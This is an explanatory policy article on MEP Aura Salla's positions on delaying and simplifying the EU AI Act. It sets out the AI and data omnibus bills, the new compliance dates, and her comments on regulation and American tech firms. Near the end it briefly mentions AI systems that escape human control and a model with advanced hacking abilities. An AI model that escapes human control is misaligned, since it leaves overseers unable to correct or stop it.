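# Aura Salla on delaying, implementing and simplifying the EU AI Act

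## The AI Act, the two omnibus proposals and Salla's part in them

Aura Salla is a Finnish member of the European Parliament (MEP) and a former head of EU affairs at Meta. On the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, Salla argues for a brief delay in applying the rules, fewer overlapping rules, and more effort to build technology in Europe. Since February 2026 Salla has also been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on a bill to simplify EU data and privacy law. Press reports often confuse this bill with the one that amended the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on the same day under almost the same name. Different MEPs led the work on the AI Act bill.

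Before joining Meta, Salla worked for the Commission, the EU body that proposes laws. According to Slush's *Aura Salla*, a speaker profile from the Helsinki start-up conference, Salla served in the private office of Jyrki Katainen, the Commission vice-president responsible for jobs, growth, investment and competitiveness. Salla then became a foreign policy and communications adviser in the European Political Strategy Centre, the in-house think tank of the Commission's then president, Jean-Claude Juncker. Salla also holds a doctorate in political science from the University of Turku, on the politicisation of the Commission during the euro crisis, according to CPDP's *Aura Salla*, a profile from a data protection conference.

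Salla held the Meta post from May 2020 to April 2023, according to *Call to withdraw Aura Salla's appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), an open letter by Transparency International EU and other watchdog groups. The letter objects to Salla's negotiating role because of that job; Salla has denied any bias. After leaving Meta, Salla sat in the Finnish Parliament until winning a seat in the European Parliament in 2024. Salla belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the chamber. The European Innovation Council's *Aura Salla* lists Salla as a full member of the industry committee (ITRE) and a substitute on the budget committee and the internal market committee (IMCO). A substitute may vote in committee only in place of an absent full member.

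### The AI Act's tiers and timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A company's duties under it depend mainly on an AI system's intended use, and much less on its technology. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk.

The Act bans uses in the top tier, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. The next tier, high risk, includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Commission says such tools need regulating because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules. A customer-service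 chatbot, for instance, must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes no special duties on minimal-risk systems such as spam filters.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the timetable depends on which one applies. The first is use in a sensitive field listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. The second is use as a safety component in a product that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The maker of a surgical robot therefore has to comply with the AI Act as well as the rules on medical devices.

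General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are hard to classify by use because the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. The Act therefore gives their providers separate duties. Providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. If a firm builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model, the firm is responsible for the high-risk tool, while the provider remains responsible for the model.

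Lawmakers staggered the start of these rules. In the original timetable:

- The bans applied from February 2025.
- The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025.
- Most high-risk duties, those for the sensitive fields in Annex III, were to apply from August 2026.
- The duties for AI in regulated products were to apply from August 2027.

The first two steps happened on time. The AI omnibus, the bill that amended the AI Act, has since postponed the two high-risk dates. It also added a ban, the Act's ninth, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026.

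### Why companies wait for standards

The main argument for postponing the high-risk rules is a shortage of technical standards. The AI Act states its requirements as general goals. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The seller of a CV-sorting tool would still have to work out which errors count, how to measure them, on which groups of applicants, and how low the error rate must be.

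A harmonised standard is meant to answer such questions. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, to turn the legal requirements into technical specifications. Once the Commission has listed a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

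Standards remain voluntary, and a company may show compliance in another way. But it then has to defend its own reading of the law, and it may learn only after launch that a regulator disagrees. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Missing standards can also change who assesses compliance. Providers of most systems in the sensitive fields may assess their own. Providers of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or substitute specifications written by the Commission. Otherwise they must use an outside assessment body.

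*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's consultations found delays in naming national supervisory authorities and assessment bodies, as well as a lack of standards and guidance. A company preparing for August 2026 could therefore know that it had a duty but not how to test for compliance or, in some countries, who would check.

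The two MEPs who led on the AI omnibus accepted this reasoning. In the committee report, which the European Parliament published in March 2026, they call a postponement "necessary" and give the late standards as the first reason. They also put some of the responsibility on the Commission, which they say should have the compliance tools ready in time to prevent further delays.

### Two proposals with almost the same name

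In Brussels, an omnibus is a bill, or a bundle of bills, that amends several existing laws at once. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* reports that the Commission proposed ten such packages in 2025, on subjects from the environment to defence. The Commission aimed to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. The digital package followed on 19 November 2025 and contained two omnibus proposals.

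The AI omnibus amends the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation. Besides moving the high-risk dates, the Commission proposed to end companies' duty to train their staff in AI, extend some concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and give its own AI Office more supervisory work. Parliament assigned the file jointly to IMCO and to LIBE, the civil liberties committee. Each committee has a rapporteur, an MEP who drafts its position and leads its negotiations. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) named Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, for IMCO and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, for LIBE. Both already belonged to Parliament's working group on applying the AI Act.

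Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, moved quickly on that file as the August 2026 deadline approached. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March, and the two reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the data omnibus would merge three laws on data sharing and public-sector data into the Data Act. It would also amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, simplify the rules on cookie banners and create a single point for reporting cybersecurity incidents. ITRE and LIBE share this file. LIBE gave its post to Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat. ITRE gave its post to the EPP group, which appointed Salla in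 February 2026.

| | AI omnibus | Data omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | COM(2025) 836 | COM(2025) 837 |
| Main laws concerned | AI Act | GDPR, cookie rules, Data Act, cybersecurity reporting |
| Committees in charge | IMCO and LIBE | ITRE and LIBE |
| Rapporteurs | Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara | Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand |
| Stage in autumn 2026 | Adopted in June | Council has a position, Parliament does not yet |

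The names are easy to confuse. "Digital omnibus" can mean the whole package or only the data half, and Parliament's legislative database labels both files "Omnibus VII". A reader could easily have taken the headline from the news service Table.Media, *Aura Salla is named rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus* (2026), to include the AI Act. However, *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (Salla, 2026), which Salla filed with Parliament, gives the procedure's full title, which lists the number of every law the bill would amend or repeal, and the AI Act is not among them.

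The data omnibus also affects AI. One of its GDPR amendments would let companies rely on "legitimate interest" when they use personal data to train AI systems. This is a legal ground for using people's data without their consent, provided that their rights do not outweigh the company's interest. The AI omnibus includes a rule on personal data that allows developers to process sensitive information to find and correct bias. Salla negotiates over the data that AI developers may use, but her role does not cover the duties that the AI Act places on their systems.

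### What a rapporteur can and cannot decide

A rapporteur's main advantage is writing the first draft of the committee's report, which lists changes to the Commission's text. Other MEPs then propose amendments to that draft. Each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to follow the file and work out compromises with the rapporteur. Once Parliament has a position, the rapporteur leads its side in the trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission. The rapporteur therefore has real influence over which ideas survive and which Parliament trades away.

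The rapporteur cannot settle the outcome alone. The committee votes on the report, the full Parliament can change or reject it, and the Council must also agree before any text becomes law. When two committees share a file, neither rapporteur alone controls even the first draft. Salla and Kaljurand's draft came out on 25 June 2026, after negotiations between ITRE and LIBE. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), it largely kept the GDPR safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions from an earlier LIBE draft.

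MEPs responded with many amendments. The privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 on the GDPR and cookie rules alone for its *Ranking* of how MEPs had handled the file. In October the member states agreed their own position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament paused its negotiations after divisions within the EPP, Salla's own group.

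Salla had none of these powers on the AI omnibus. Parliament had asked ITRE for an opinion, which is a set of amendments that one committee suggests to those in charge, and drafting it might have given Salla a smaller role. The legal affairs, culture and transport committees each sent an opinion, but ITRE decided not to on 28 January 2026, two weeks before Salla's appointment to the data file. *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, by Stieffatre, does not list Salla among the shadow rapporteurs either.

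As a substitute member of IMCO, Salla could have stood in for an absent colleague when IMCO and LIBE voted on 18 March, but Salla is not among the 118 members in the roll call. Any MEP may also propose amendments in committee. The final report prints the successful amendments without their authors' names, so it doesn't show whether any were Salla's. In the full Parliament, Salla had one of about 700 votes, and whatever influence an MEP can have within the political group that Salla shared with Kokalari.

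## A short delay with legal certainty

Salla's case for a delay rests on two public remarks, from April and June 2025, before the Commission had proposed any change to the AI Act. In April Salla complained that nobody knew how the EU would enforce the Act. In June Salla suggested a short postponement, but warned that companies also needed a stable law.

### The complaint in April and the suggestion in June

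Salla made the April remark at a conference on EU digital rules organised by the European Policy Information Center, a network of free-market think tanks. "Nobody understands how the AI act will be enforced in August," Salla said, according to Brussels Signal's *EU ‘doesn’t know what it’s doing with digital laws’*. Salla added that this made the market less predictable and hurt competitiveness. The article wrongly describes the Act as still under debate in Parliament, so Salla's direct quotations are its most useful part.

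The duties for general-purpose models were due to begin that August, but providers were still waiting for the document explaining how to comply. *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Andrews's June article for the privacy association IAPP, reported that some countries had not yet set up a lead authority either. Salla's complaint therefore had a basis, although penalties were further off than she implied. The Commission's AI Office could enforce these duties only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from the technology law society SCL.

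Salla also said the industry committee, ITRE, did not feel included. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, had visited the committee but had said "nothing concrete", and MEPs could not send the Commission a clear message without knowing its plans. Salla was criticising a politician from her own Finnish party. ITRE later got a formal chance to suggest amendments to the AI omnibus but declined it.

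Salla also disagreed with Virkkunen about small firms. Brussels Signal reports Virkkunen's view that the Act did not concern them. Salla replied that small firms work for bigger companies and want to grow. The law supports Salla on this point, because although it gives small firms some concessions, a three-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants is still the provider of a high-risk system.

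By early June the Commission was discussing a "stop the clock", Brussels shorthand for postponing the dates when parts of a law begin to apply. On 4 June Salla said a short delay might help to "get our act together", Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act pause should not hinder legal stability, EU lawmaker says* for the news service MLex. Salla also warned against an excessive delay and said that constantly revising the law would leave companies unsure of their obligations. In the quoted remark, Salla did not say how many months the delay should last or which duties it should cover.

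A delay and legal certainty are hard to combine. A delay can reduce uncertainty about how to comply if the EU uses the time to finish its standards and guidance. But the EU can move a date in the Act only by amending it, which takes months. During those months the old date remains the law, and companies have to guess whether it will change. A company that prepares on time may find that it spent the money too early, while a competitor that waited loses nothing. An open bill also lets lawmakers change other parts of the law. Keeping the delay short and avoiding repeated revision would limit these problems but not remove them.

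Virkkunen described the same problem to ministers two days after Salla's remark, saying that discussion of a delay had "already created much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to engage with the process (speech quoted by Andrews).

### Where other politicians stood in June 2025

Virkkunen was speaking at a meeting of EU ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June. Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a stop-the-clock mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Czechia went furthest: its deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, proposed a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, because companies needed more time to meet such complex requirements. Germany was open to an extension, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*.

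Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, was more cautious. He supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and spoke of "synchronizing our clocks" instead of stopping the clock. Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing some parts of the Act if the standards and guidelines were not ready in time. Salla was closer to Virkkunen than to Czechia, since she and Virkkunen both accepted a limited delay and worried about legal certainty.

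In *Don't abandon our values*, Kai Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben argued against a pause. Zenner advises Axel Voss, a German EPP member who helped to negotiate the AI Act. Hallensleben chairs the CEN-CENELEC group that is writing the Act's technical standards, so he knew firsthand why they were late. The two warned that a significant delay without a compelling reason would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI firms. They thought it would also signal that the EU had lost confidence in its own law, and confirm its reputation for writing rules well and enforcing them badly. The US government had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcement, and they did not want the EU to trade away its rules under that pressure.

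They wanted to fix unclear enforcement by adding administrative capacity. They proposed a single package of guidance and checklists for small firms, and suggested that the EU consider a central agency to enforce its digital laws. But they conceded that "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative", so they differed little from Salla on the length of a delay. They were mainly concerned with the EU's authority as a regulator, while Salla spoke mostly about how prepared the EU was and what companies could plan for.

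Zenner also warned Andrews that any change would have to go back through the legislative process, and that substantial revisions would take longer than a change of dates. Voss and others had said during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too tight.

### The code of practice

Part of the pressure for a delay came from the late code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The code was due by 2 May 2025. In June, the European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the Commission that the August start date left companies too little time because the code was still unfinished.

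The Commission received the final version of the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced ones. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

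Several of the Act's negotiators had objected to an earlier draft of the code, which let providers of the most capable models choose whether to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They included Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council, and five sitting MEPs, among them Voss and the Act's former co-rapporteur Brando Benifei. They argued that the Act makes assessing these risks compulsory, and that a voluntary code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. They too appealed to legal certainty, but to defend stricter duties.

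Salla has made no known public statement on the code in English or Finnish. Her general remarks about enforcement do not show which side she would have taken in this dispute.

In April, Salla complained about the deadline for the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties began on time. Lawmakers later agreed to delay the high-risk duties, which did not change the deadline she had complained about.

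### How the delay became law

The Commission's signals remained mixed for months. In September 2025 Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told MEPs that there would be no "overall moratorium" on the Act, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The two positions are compatible because the proposal left much of the Act in place, but a company that made high-risk software could easily have understood Volman to mean that its deadline would hold.

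The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. MEPs made those two deadlines the fixed starting dates to ensure "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

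Parliament adopted this position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) shows that Salla voted in favour, as did every other EPP member who took part, including Voss. The vote confirms that Salla backed the fixed dates as part of the whole text, but it is weak evidence of Salla's own reasons because the group was unanimous.

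The talks with the Council then ran close to the August deadline, and the Greens blamed the EPP. In a press release, *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, Greens/EFA accused the EPP's negotiator of stalling for hours and said that Virkkunen had then proposed a two-week break. They warned that the EU might fail to postpone the duties before they took effect. This is one party's account of its opponents, and it does not mention Salla. But the risk was real, since the old dates would have applied without a new law.

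The deal that Parliament and the Council reached in May won 146 fewer votes in June than Parliament's own position had won in March, and 174 MEPs abstained. Of those who abstained, 135 belonged to the European Conservatives and Reformists, Patriots for Europe, and Europe of Sovereign Nations, three groups on the right whose members had mostly voted for Parliament's position in March. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, also reported divisions among French MEPs, and 57 of the 73 who took part in the June vote abstained.

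The EPP remained almost united. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists 167 members in favour, none against, one abstaining and 16 not voting. Salla therefore did not vote against, but these totals do not show whether she voted in favour, abstained or did not vote.

The Council of the European Union adopted the law on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026). AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a software vendor's page, gives 27 July as the date the law entered into force. That was six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

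| Duties | Original date | New date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| High-risk systems in sensitive fields, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

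The data omnibus, Salla's own file, changes none of these dates.

### What a maker of hiring software gained

A company that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, had two years to prepare for the high-risk duties when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The delay extends that to three years and four months. On the day of Salla's June remark, the company had about 14 months left. Counted from the same day, the new date gives it about 30.

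Salla set no limit in her remark, so whether 16 months is "short" depends on the comparison. It is two-thirds of the two years that Czechia wanted, but much longer than the "few more months" that Zenner and Hallensleben were ready to accept. For job applicants, the delay means another 16 months without the Act's requirements for data quality and human oversight in hiring software. Most of the company's obligations will be the same on the new date. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises businesses to treat the changes mainly as extra time to comply rather than a material relaxation of their duties.

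The fixed date gives the company something definite to plan for. Under the Commission's version, a future Commission decision could have started the duties earlier. But this certainty came very late. For seven months after the Commission's proposal, the company had one date in the law and a later one in a bill that might not pass in time. If it paid for testing and documentation in spring 2026, it did so more than a year and a half before it had to. Salla had warned of uncertainty from long delays and repeated revision, but here a single revision caused it.

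Even with a fixed date, the company also needs the technical standards. If they are still missing in December 2027, it will have to comply without them, unless lawmakers postpone the duties again. A second postponement would be the kind of repeated revision that Salla opposed.

Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the law for a different reason. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, published on the legal site Verfassungsblog on 1 September, Raposo argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline cannot fix. This is a strong objection to delay as a complete solution. It is weaker against a delay meant to let the EU finish its standards, because the case for that delay assumes that the duties are workable once companies know how to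 meet them. Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led on the AI omnibus, defended it on similar grounds in Parliament's announcement of the June vote, saying the aim was legal certainty through longer timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

Both of Salla's concerns from 2025 remain. The AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, but its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Some MEPs have also proposed adding liability rules to the Act, which would mean amending it again.

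## Simplification, innovation and risk-based rules

Salla has said much more about simplifying EU digital law than about postponing it. She has made several different claims since late 2024. Most are about digital law in general, and only some fit the AI Act well.

### Overlapping laws

Salla's broadest claim is that several EU laws often regulate the same activity. In an op-ed of 21 April 2026, *To compete in AI, the EU needs integrated infrastructure* (Salla, 2026), she wrote that small and medium-sized firms often face "overlapping compliance requirements". For example, a public employment office that uses software to rank job-seekers has to assess the risks to their privacy under the GDPR and to their other rights under the AI Act, and some of the work is the same for both.

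In July 2026 Salla added that the burden falls mainly on European companies. In *Suojelemme samppanjaa ja juustoja, mutta emme ymmärrä datan arvoa, sanoo Aura Salla* (Rämö, 2026), an interview for the Finnish magazine Suomen Kuvalehti, she argues that Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta have armies of lawyers to fight over what the rules mean, and that European firms have nothing comparable.

This argument is mostly about company size. The cost of studying a law and documenting a product doesn't rise much with sales, so it takes a bigger share of a small firm's revenue, whether the firm is in Helsinki or Texas. Nationality matters less directly, because Europe has few technology companies as large as the American ones, and a European start-up usually sells first in its home market, where EU rules apply from the beginning. But some EU laws affect American companies more. The Digital Markets Act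 (DMA), which limits how the largest online platforms can use their power over other businesses, applies mostly to American firms.

But European start-ups make the same complaint. In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), its response to the Commission's consultation, the European AI Forum said that overlapping transparency duties, duplicate documentation and uneven enforcement between countries raise costs and slow innovation.

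Salla's own work on overlapping rules concerns data law more than the AI Act. When the EPP Group held a hearing for her and Oliver Schenk, another of its members, it described the problem as overlapping requirements in "data governance, privacy, and cybersecurity". Salla moderated a panel with speakers from Siemens, an association of automotive data publishers and the start-up lobby France Digitale, according to the EPP Group (2026) programme.

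### Enforcement and rules that nobody can apply

In an interview with WIRED in late 2024, Salla accepted the aims of the DMA but said that the EU should enforce its existing laws before writing more. Brussels Signal reported that in April 2025 she told a Brussels conference that regulators "do not always understand what they try to enforce". If she is right, enforcing first would require more expertise inside the authorities. Zenner and Hallensleben proposed something similar as an alternative to a pause. Meta (2026) also asked the Commission to halt new digital laws, but to review and reform the existing ones first.

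By April 2026 Salla had shifted her emphasis from enforcing the laws to changing them. In the op-ed she calls for reform "grounded in deregulation and harmonization". She argues that a rule nobody can apply is "not a safeguard but a burden", and that European companies' foreign competitors do not bear it.

The first half of that claim is sound. A rejected job applicant gains nothing from an accuracy requirement that no company knows how to test. But the EU can respond by writing the missing standard or by dropping the requirement, and only writing the standard would protect the applicant. The second half is only partly true. An American company that sells hiring software in the EU has the same duties under the AI Act as a Finnish one, but it has an advantage because it can grow at home first without those duties.

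Salla also says that simplification "is not about diluting data protection or weakening security and privacy". In FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), European technology associations likewise describe clear, risk-based rules as a precondition for both business growth and privacy. Privacy campaigners dispute this in Salla's case. The *Data Privacy Ranking* on the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counts 43 of her amendments to the data omnibus as lowering privacy protection and 8 as raising it. The count depends on the campaigners' own judgement of each amendment, but it suggests that her proposals did more than cut duplication.

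### Data for training AI

At the April 2025 conference, Salla also said that developers need "behavioural" data, rather than private data, to train AI, and that European companies do not have enough of it. "We rely a lot on the US for that," she added. Behavioural data records what people do, such as which links they click or how long they watch a video.

EU law does not separate the two in this way. Under the GDPR, any information about an identifiable person is personal data, so a record of one customer's clicks counts even if it reveals nothing intimate. Salla's claim also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Companies that recommend videos or products depend heavily on behavioural data, while chatbot developers train their models largely on text.

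In 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on the public posts and comments of EU users. Regulators asked it to wait while they examined whether this was legal, and Meta paused the plan in the EU but went ahead with its AI technology in the UK, according to The Irish Times' *European Union risks becoming the 'museum of the world'* (2025). Meta already had plenty of data and needed legal certainty about using it, but legal certainty would do little for the companies that Salla described, because they lack the data itself.

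The privacy campaigner Max Schrems has made a similar objection to the Commission's package, saying that it has "no benefits for European SMEs" and opens the floodgates for the "big guys". Linklaters, the law firm that quotes Schrems, considers it extremely hard to train a model on internet text within the current GDPR, because such text mixes ordinary information with sensitive details such as people's health or politics. That problem affects European developers as much as American ones, and the European AI Forum also lists restrictive rules on data use among its members' problems. So Schrems's "no benefits" probably goes too far. But looser rules would most help companies that already have a lot of data, and they would not close the gap that Salla complained about.

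### What the AI omnibus simplified

The AI omnibus, which Salla did not negotiate, shows what simplification has meant for the AI Act so far. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, described the main changes in *AI Omnibus: deregulation at the expense of fundamental rights* (ECNL, 2026).

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified compliance | Small and medium-sized firms | Also firms with fewer than 750 employees and turnover under €150 million |
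| AI safety components in machinery | AI Act and machinery law | Machinery law only |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it |
| Use of sensitive data to find and correct bias | High-risk systems | All AI systems |
| Systems in high-risk fields that providers judge harmless | Public registration, with reasons | Public registration, without reasons |
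| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Required | Still required, but may refer to the GDPR assessment |

The 750-employee limit most closely reflects Salla's argument that small firms want to grow. A company used to lose its concessions when it passed 250 employees, which made growth more expensive, but now it can keep them until it reaches the new limit. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the final text of the AI omnibus, applies this mainly to documentation. ECNL objects that the Commission has not yet explained what "simplified" compliance will involve, and that the limit may soon rise to 1,000 employees.

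The change does much less to address Salla's other point, that small firms supply bigger ones. A three-person company that makes hiring software already had the concessions. Its larger customers have duties of their own and will still ask it for evidence that the software works properly.

Lawmakers reduced the AI Act's overlap with product law mainly by taking machinery out. Manufacturers had pressed for this kind of change. *EU red tape is killing Europe's AI boom, but it's fixable*, from Finland's technology industry federation, Teknologiateollisuus, argues for removing duplication "without lowering standards". ECNL doubts that the existing machinery rules are sufficient. Two laws can cover the same machine but address different risks. For example, a rule about moving parts may protect a worker's hands without requiring anyone to check the data behind the software that controls those parts.

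Parliament's March position, which Salla voted for, would have gone further by allowing less strict AI Act duties for products that other laws already regulate, the European Parliament announced. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that under the committees' draft, AI medical devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk duties. The final law removed only machinery from the Act's scope, so makers of surgical robots must still follow two sets of rules.

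The fundamental rights assessment is a better example of what Salla says she wants. The employment office can now refer to its GDPR assessment instead of repeating the same material, but must still consider the effects on job-seekers' other rights. ECNL itself had recommended this.

The simpler rule on staff training, by contrast, gives weaker protection. A duty to support learning is easier to meet than the vague standard of "sufficient" knowledge of AI. ECNL fears that the people responsible for overseeing AI systems will lack the skill or confidence to challenge a wrong decision, for example about someone's welfare payments.

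ECNL also criticises the process, saying that the Commission gave no proper account of the effects on fundamental rights and invited mainly companies to its preparatory meetings. Many businesses were disappointed too. Linklaters called the proposals "modest". In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the whole simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

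### Risk tiers and the most advanced models

Salla has made no known public statement on whether the AI Act puts the right uses in the right risk tiers, or on what the EU should do about severe risks from the most advanced models, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. She discussed the Act on a podcast, and the episode notes for Pihlaja's *Can Europe Lead in AI* mention the Act's "real-world implications" and "trustworthy, competitive AI", but neither of these questions.

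In her July interview, she told Rämö that Americans take risks and apologise later if necessary, while Europeans try to remove risks in advance through laws such as the GDPR. This is only partly true of the AI Act, because most of its advance safeguards apply only to high-risk systems.

Salla came closest to discussing advanced models in May 2026, when she said the EU's AI Office "will never have access" to the parts of American companies that matter most, according to The Statesman's *‘American companies think we are fools’*. At the time, European politicians were angry about Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had given some companies and the US government early access to it, but not the EU.

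Her "never" was a prediction, since the Commission's powers over general-purpose models had not yet taken effect when she spoke. Those powers include demanding documents and, if necessary, access to the models themselves. Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This answers only part of her complaint, because a voluntary offer to a different agency is much weaker than a right to inspect. Virkkunen is more confident in the law. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that in October she thought existing legislation could deal with AI systems that escape control.

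If Salla is right about access, it is unclear what should replace inspection. A European alternative to an American model could be just as dangerous, and someone would have to test it too.

### Specialised AI, energy and capital

Only a small part of the April op-ed is about simplification. Most of the op-ed is about building capacity, because in Salla's view Europe has for years "written the rules for technologies it did not build".

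Salla writes that Europe does not need to win the race in general-purpose AI, where latecomers are at a disadvantage. She would rather it build specialised models for industry, medical diagnosis, legal analysis and science, and names Robovision, Syntho and Noxtua as companies that already show this can work. Public investment and government purchasing would help such firms find customers. Training and running AI also takes a lot of electricity, so she wants more renewable energy, small nuclear reactors and better grids. She had complained a year earlier that European companies "call the US" when they need money, and she wants member states to integrate their capital markets so that growing companies can raise it in Europe.

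Changing the AI Act would do little for most of this programme, because an omnibus cannot get a company a grid connection or an investor. But Salla's advice to focus on specialised AI would make the risk tiers more important for Europe, since its companies would increasingly have to deal with the high-risk rules. The op-ed does not mention these rules, which often apply to software for medical diagnosis and cover many tools for schools, employers and courts. The most demanding duties for general-purpose models apply largely to American developers.

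### From American regulation to "get rid of"

Salla's view of American technology companies has changed a great deal. In the WIRED interview of late 2024, she said that they should be regulated "first and foremost" in the United States. In the April 2026 op-ed, she objected that Europe's largest banks depend on American cloud providers and that its hospitals keep patient data on servers subject to US surveillance laws. She called for binding commitments on storing data in Europe and on fair market access.

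Two weeks later, at a Politico event in Brussels on 5 May, she went much further, saying that Europe needed to "get rid of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta" and focus on its own companies, according to the Irish news site Gript. Asked about restricting exports of European chip-making technology to punish the United States, she agreed and said the EU should be "much more brutal". "Maybe it is protectionist," she added, "but come on, look at what Trump is doing."

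The date matches Politico's AI & Tech Week, which the European Internet Forum (2026) lists for 5 to 7 May. Politico has published no known transcript. The Statesman does not name the event, but it quotes Salla in almost the same words about pushing American companies "completely out" of the market. Only Gript includes the sentence naming the five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them, although the anger over Mythos was about Anthropic.

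Many European politicians moved in the same direction. *How Trump Supercharged the EU's Tech Independence Push* (Pollet, 2026) attributes the shift to Donald Trump's threats towards Greenland, sanctions against international officials and use of Europe's dependence on American firms as leverage. But few went as far as Salla. The Commission's June plan aimed to strengthen European companies rather than shut out American ones, according to *EU plots long game against US digital supremacy* (Pollet, 2026). Even EU Reporter's *Does Europe need tech sovereignty?*, an opinion article defending Salla, argues only for building European technology and relying less on American suppliers.

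Her calls for simplification and for removing American companies have a common basis. In May she said these companies were "just fooling around with us" over EU regulation. If the rules cannot control American companies and mainly slow down European ones, it makes sense to cut the rules and build alternatives to the American companies.

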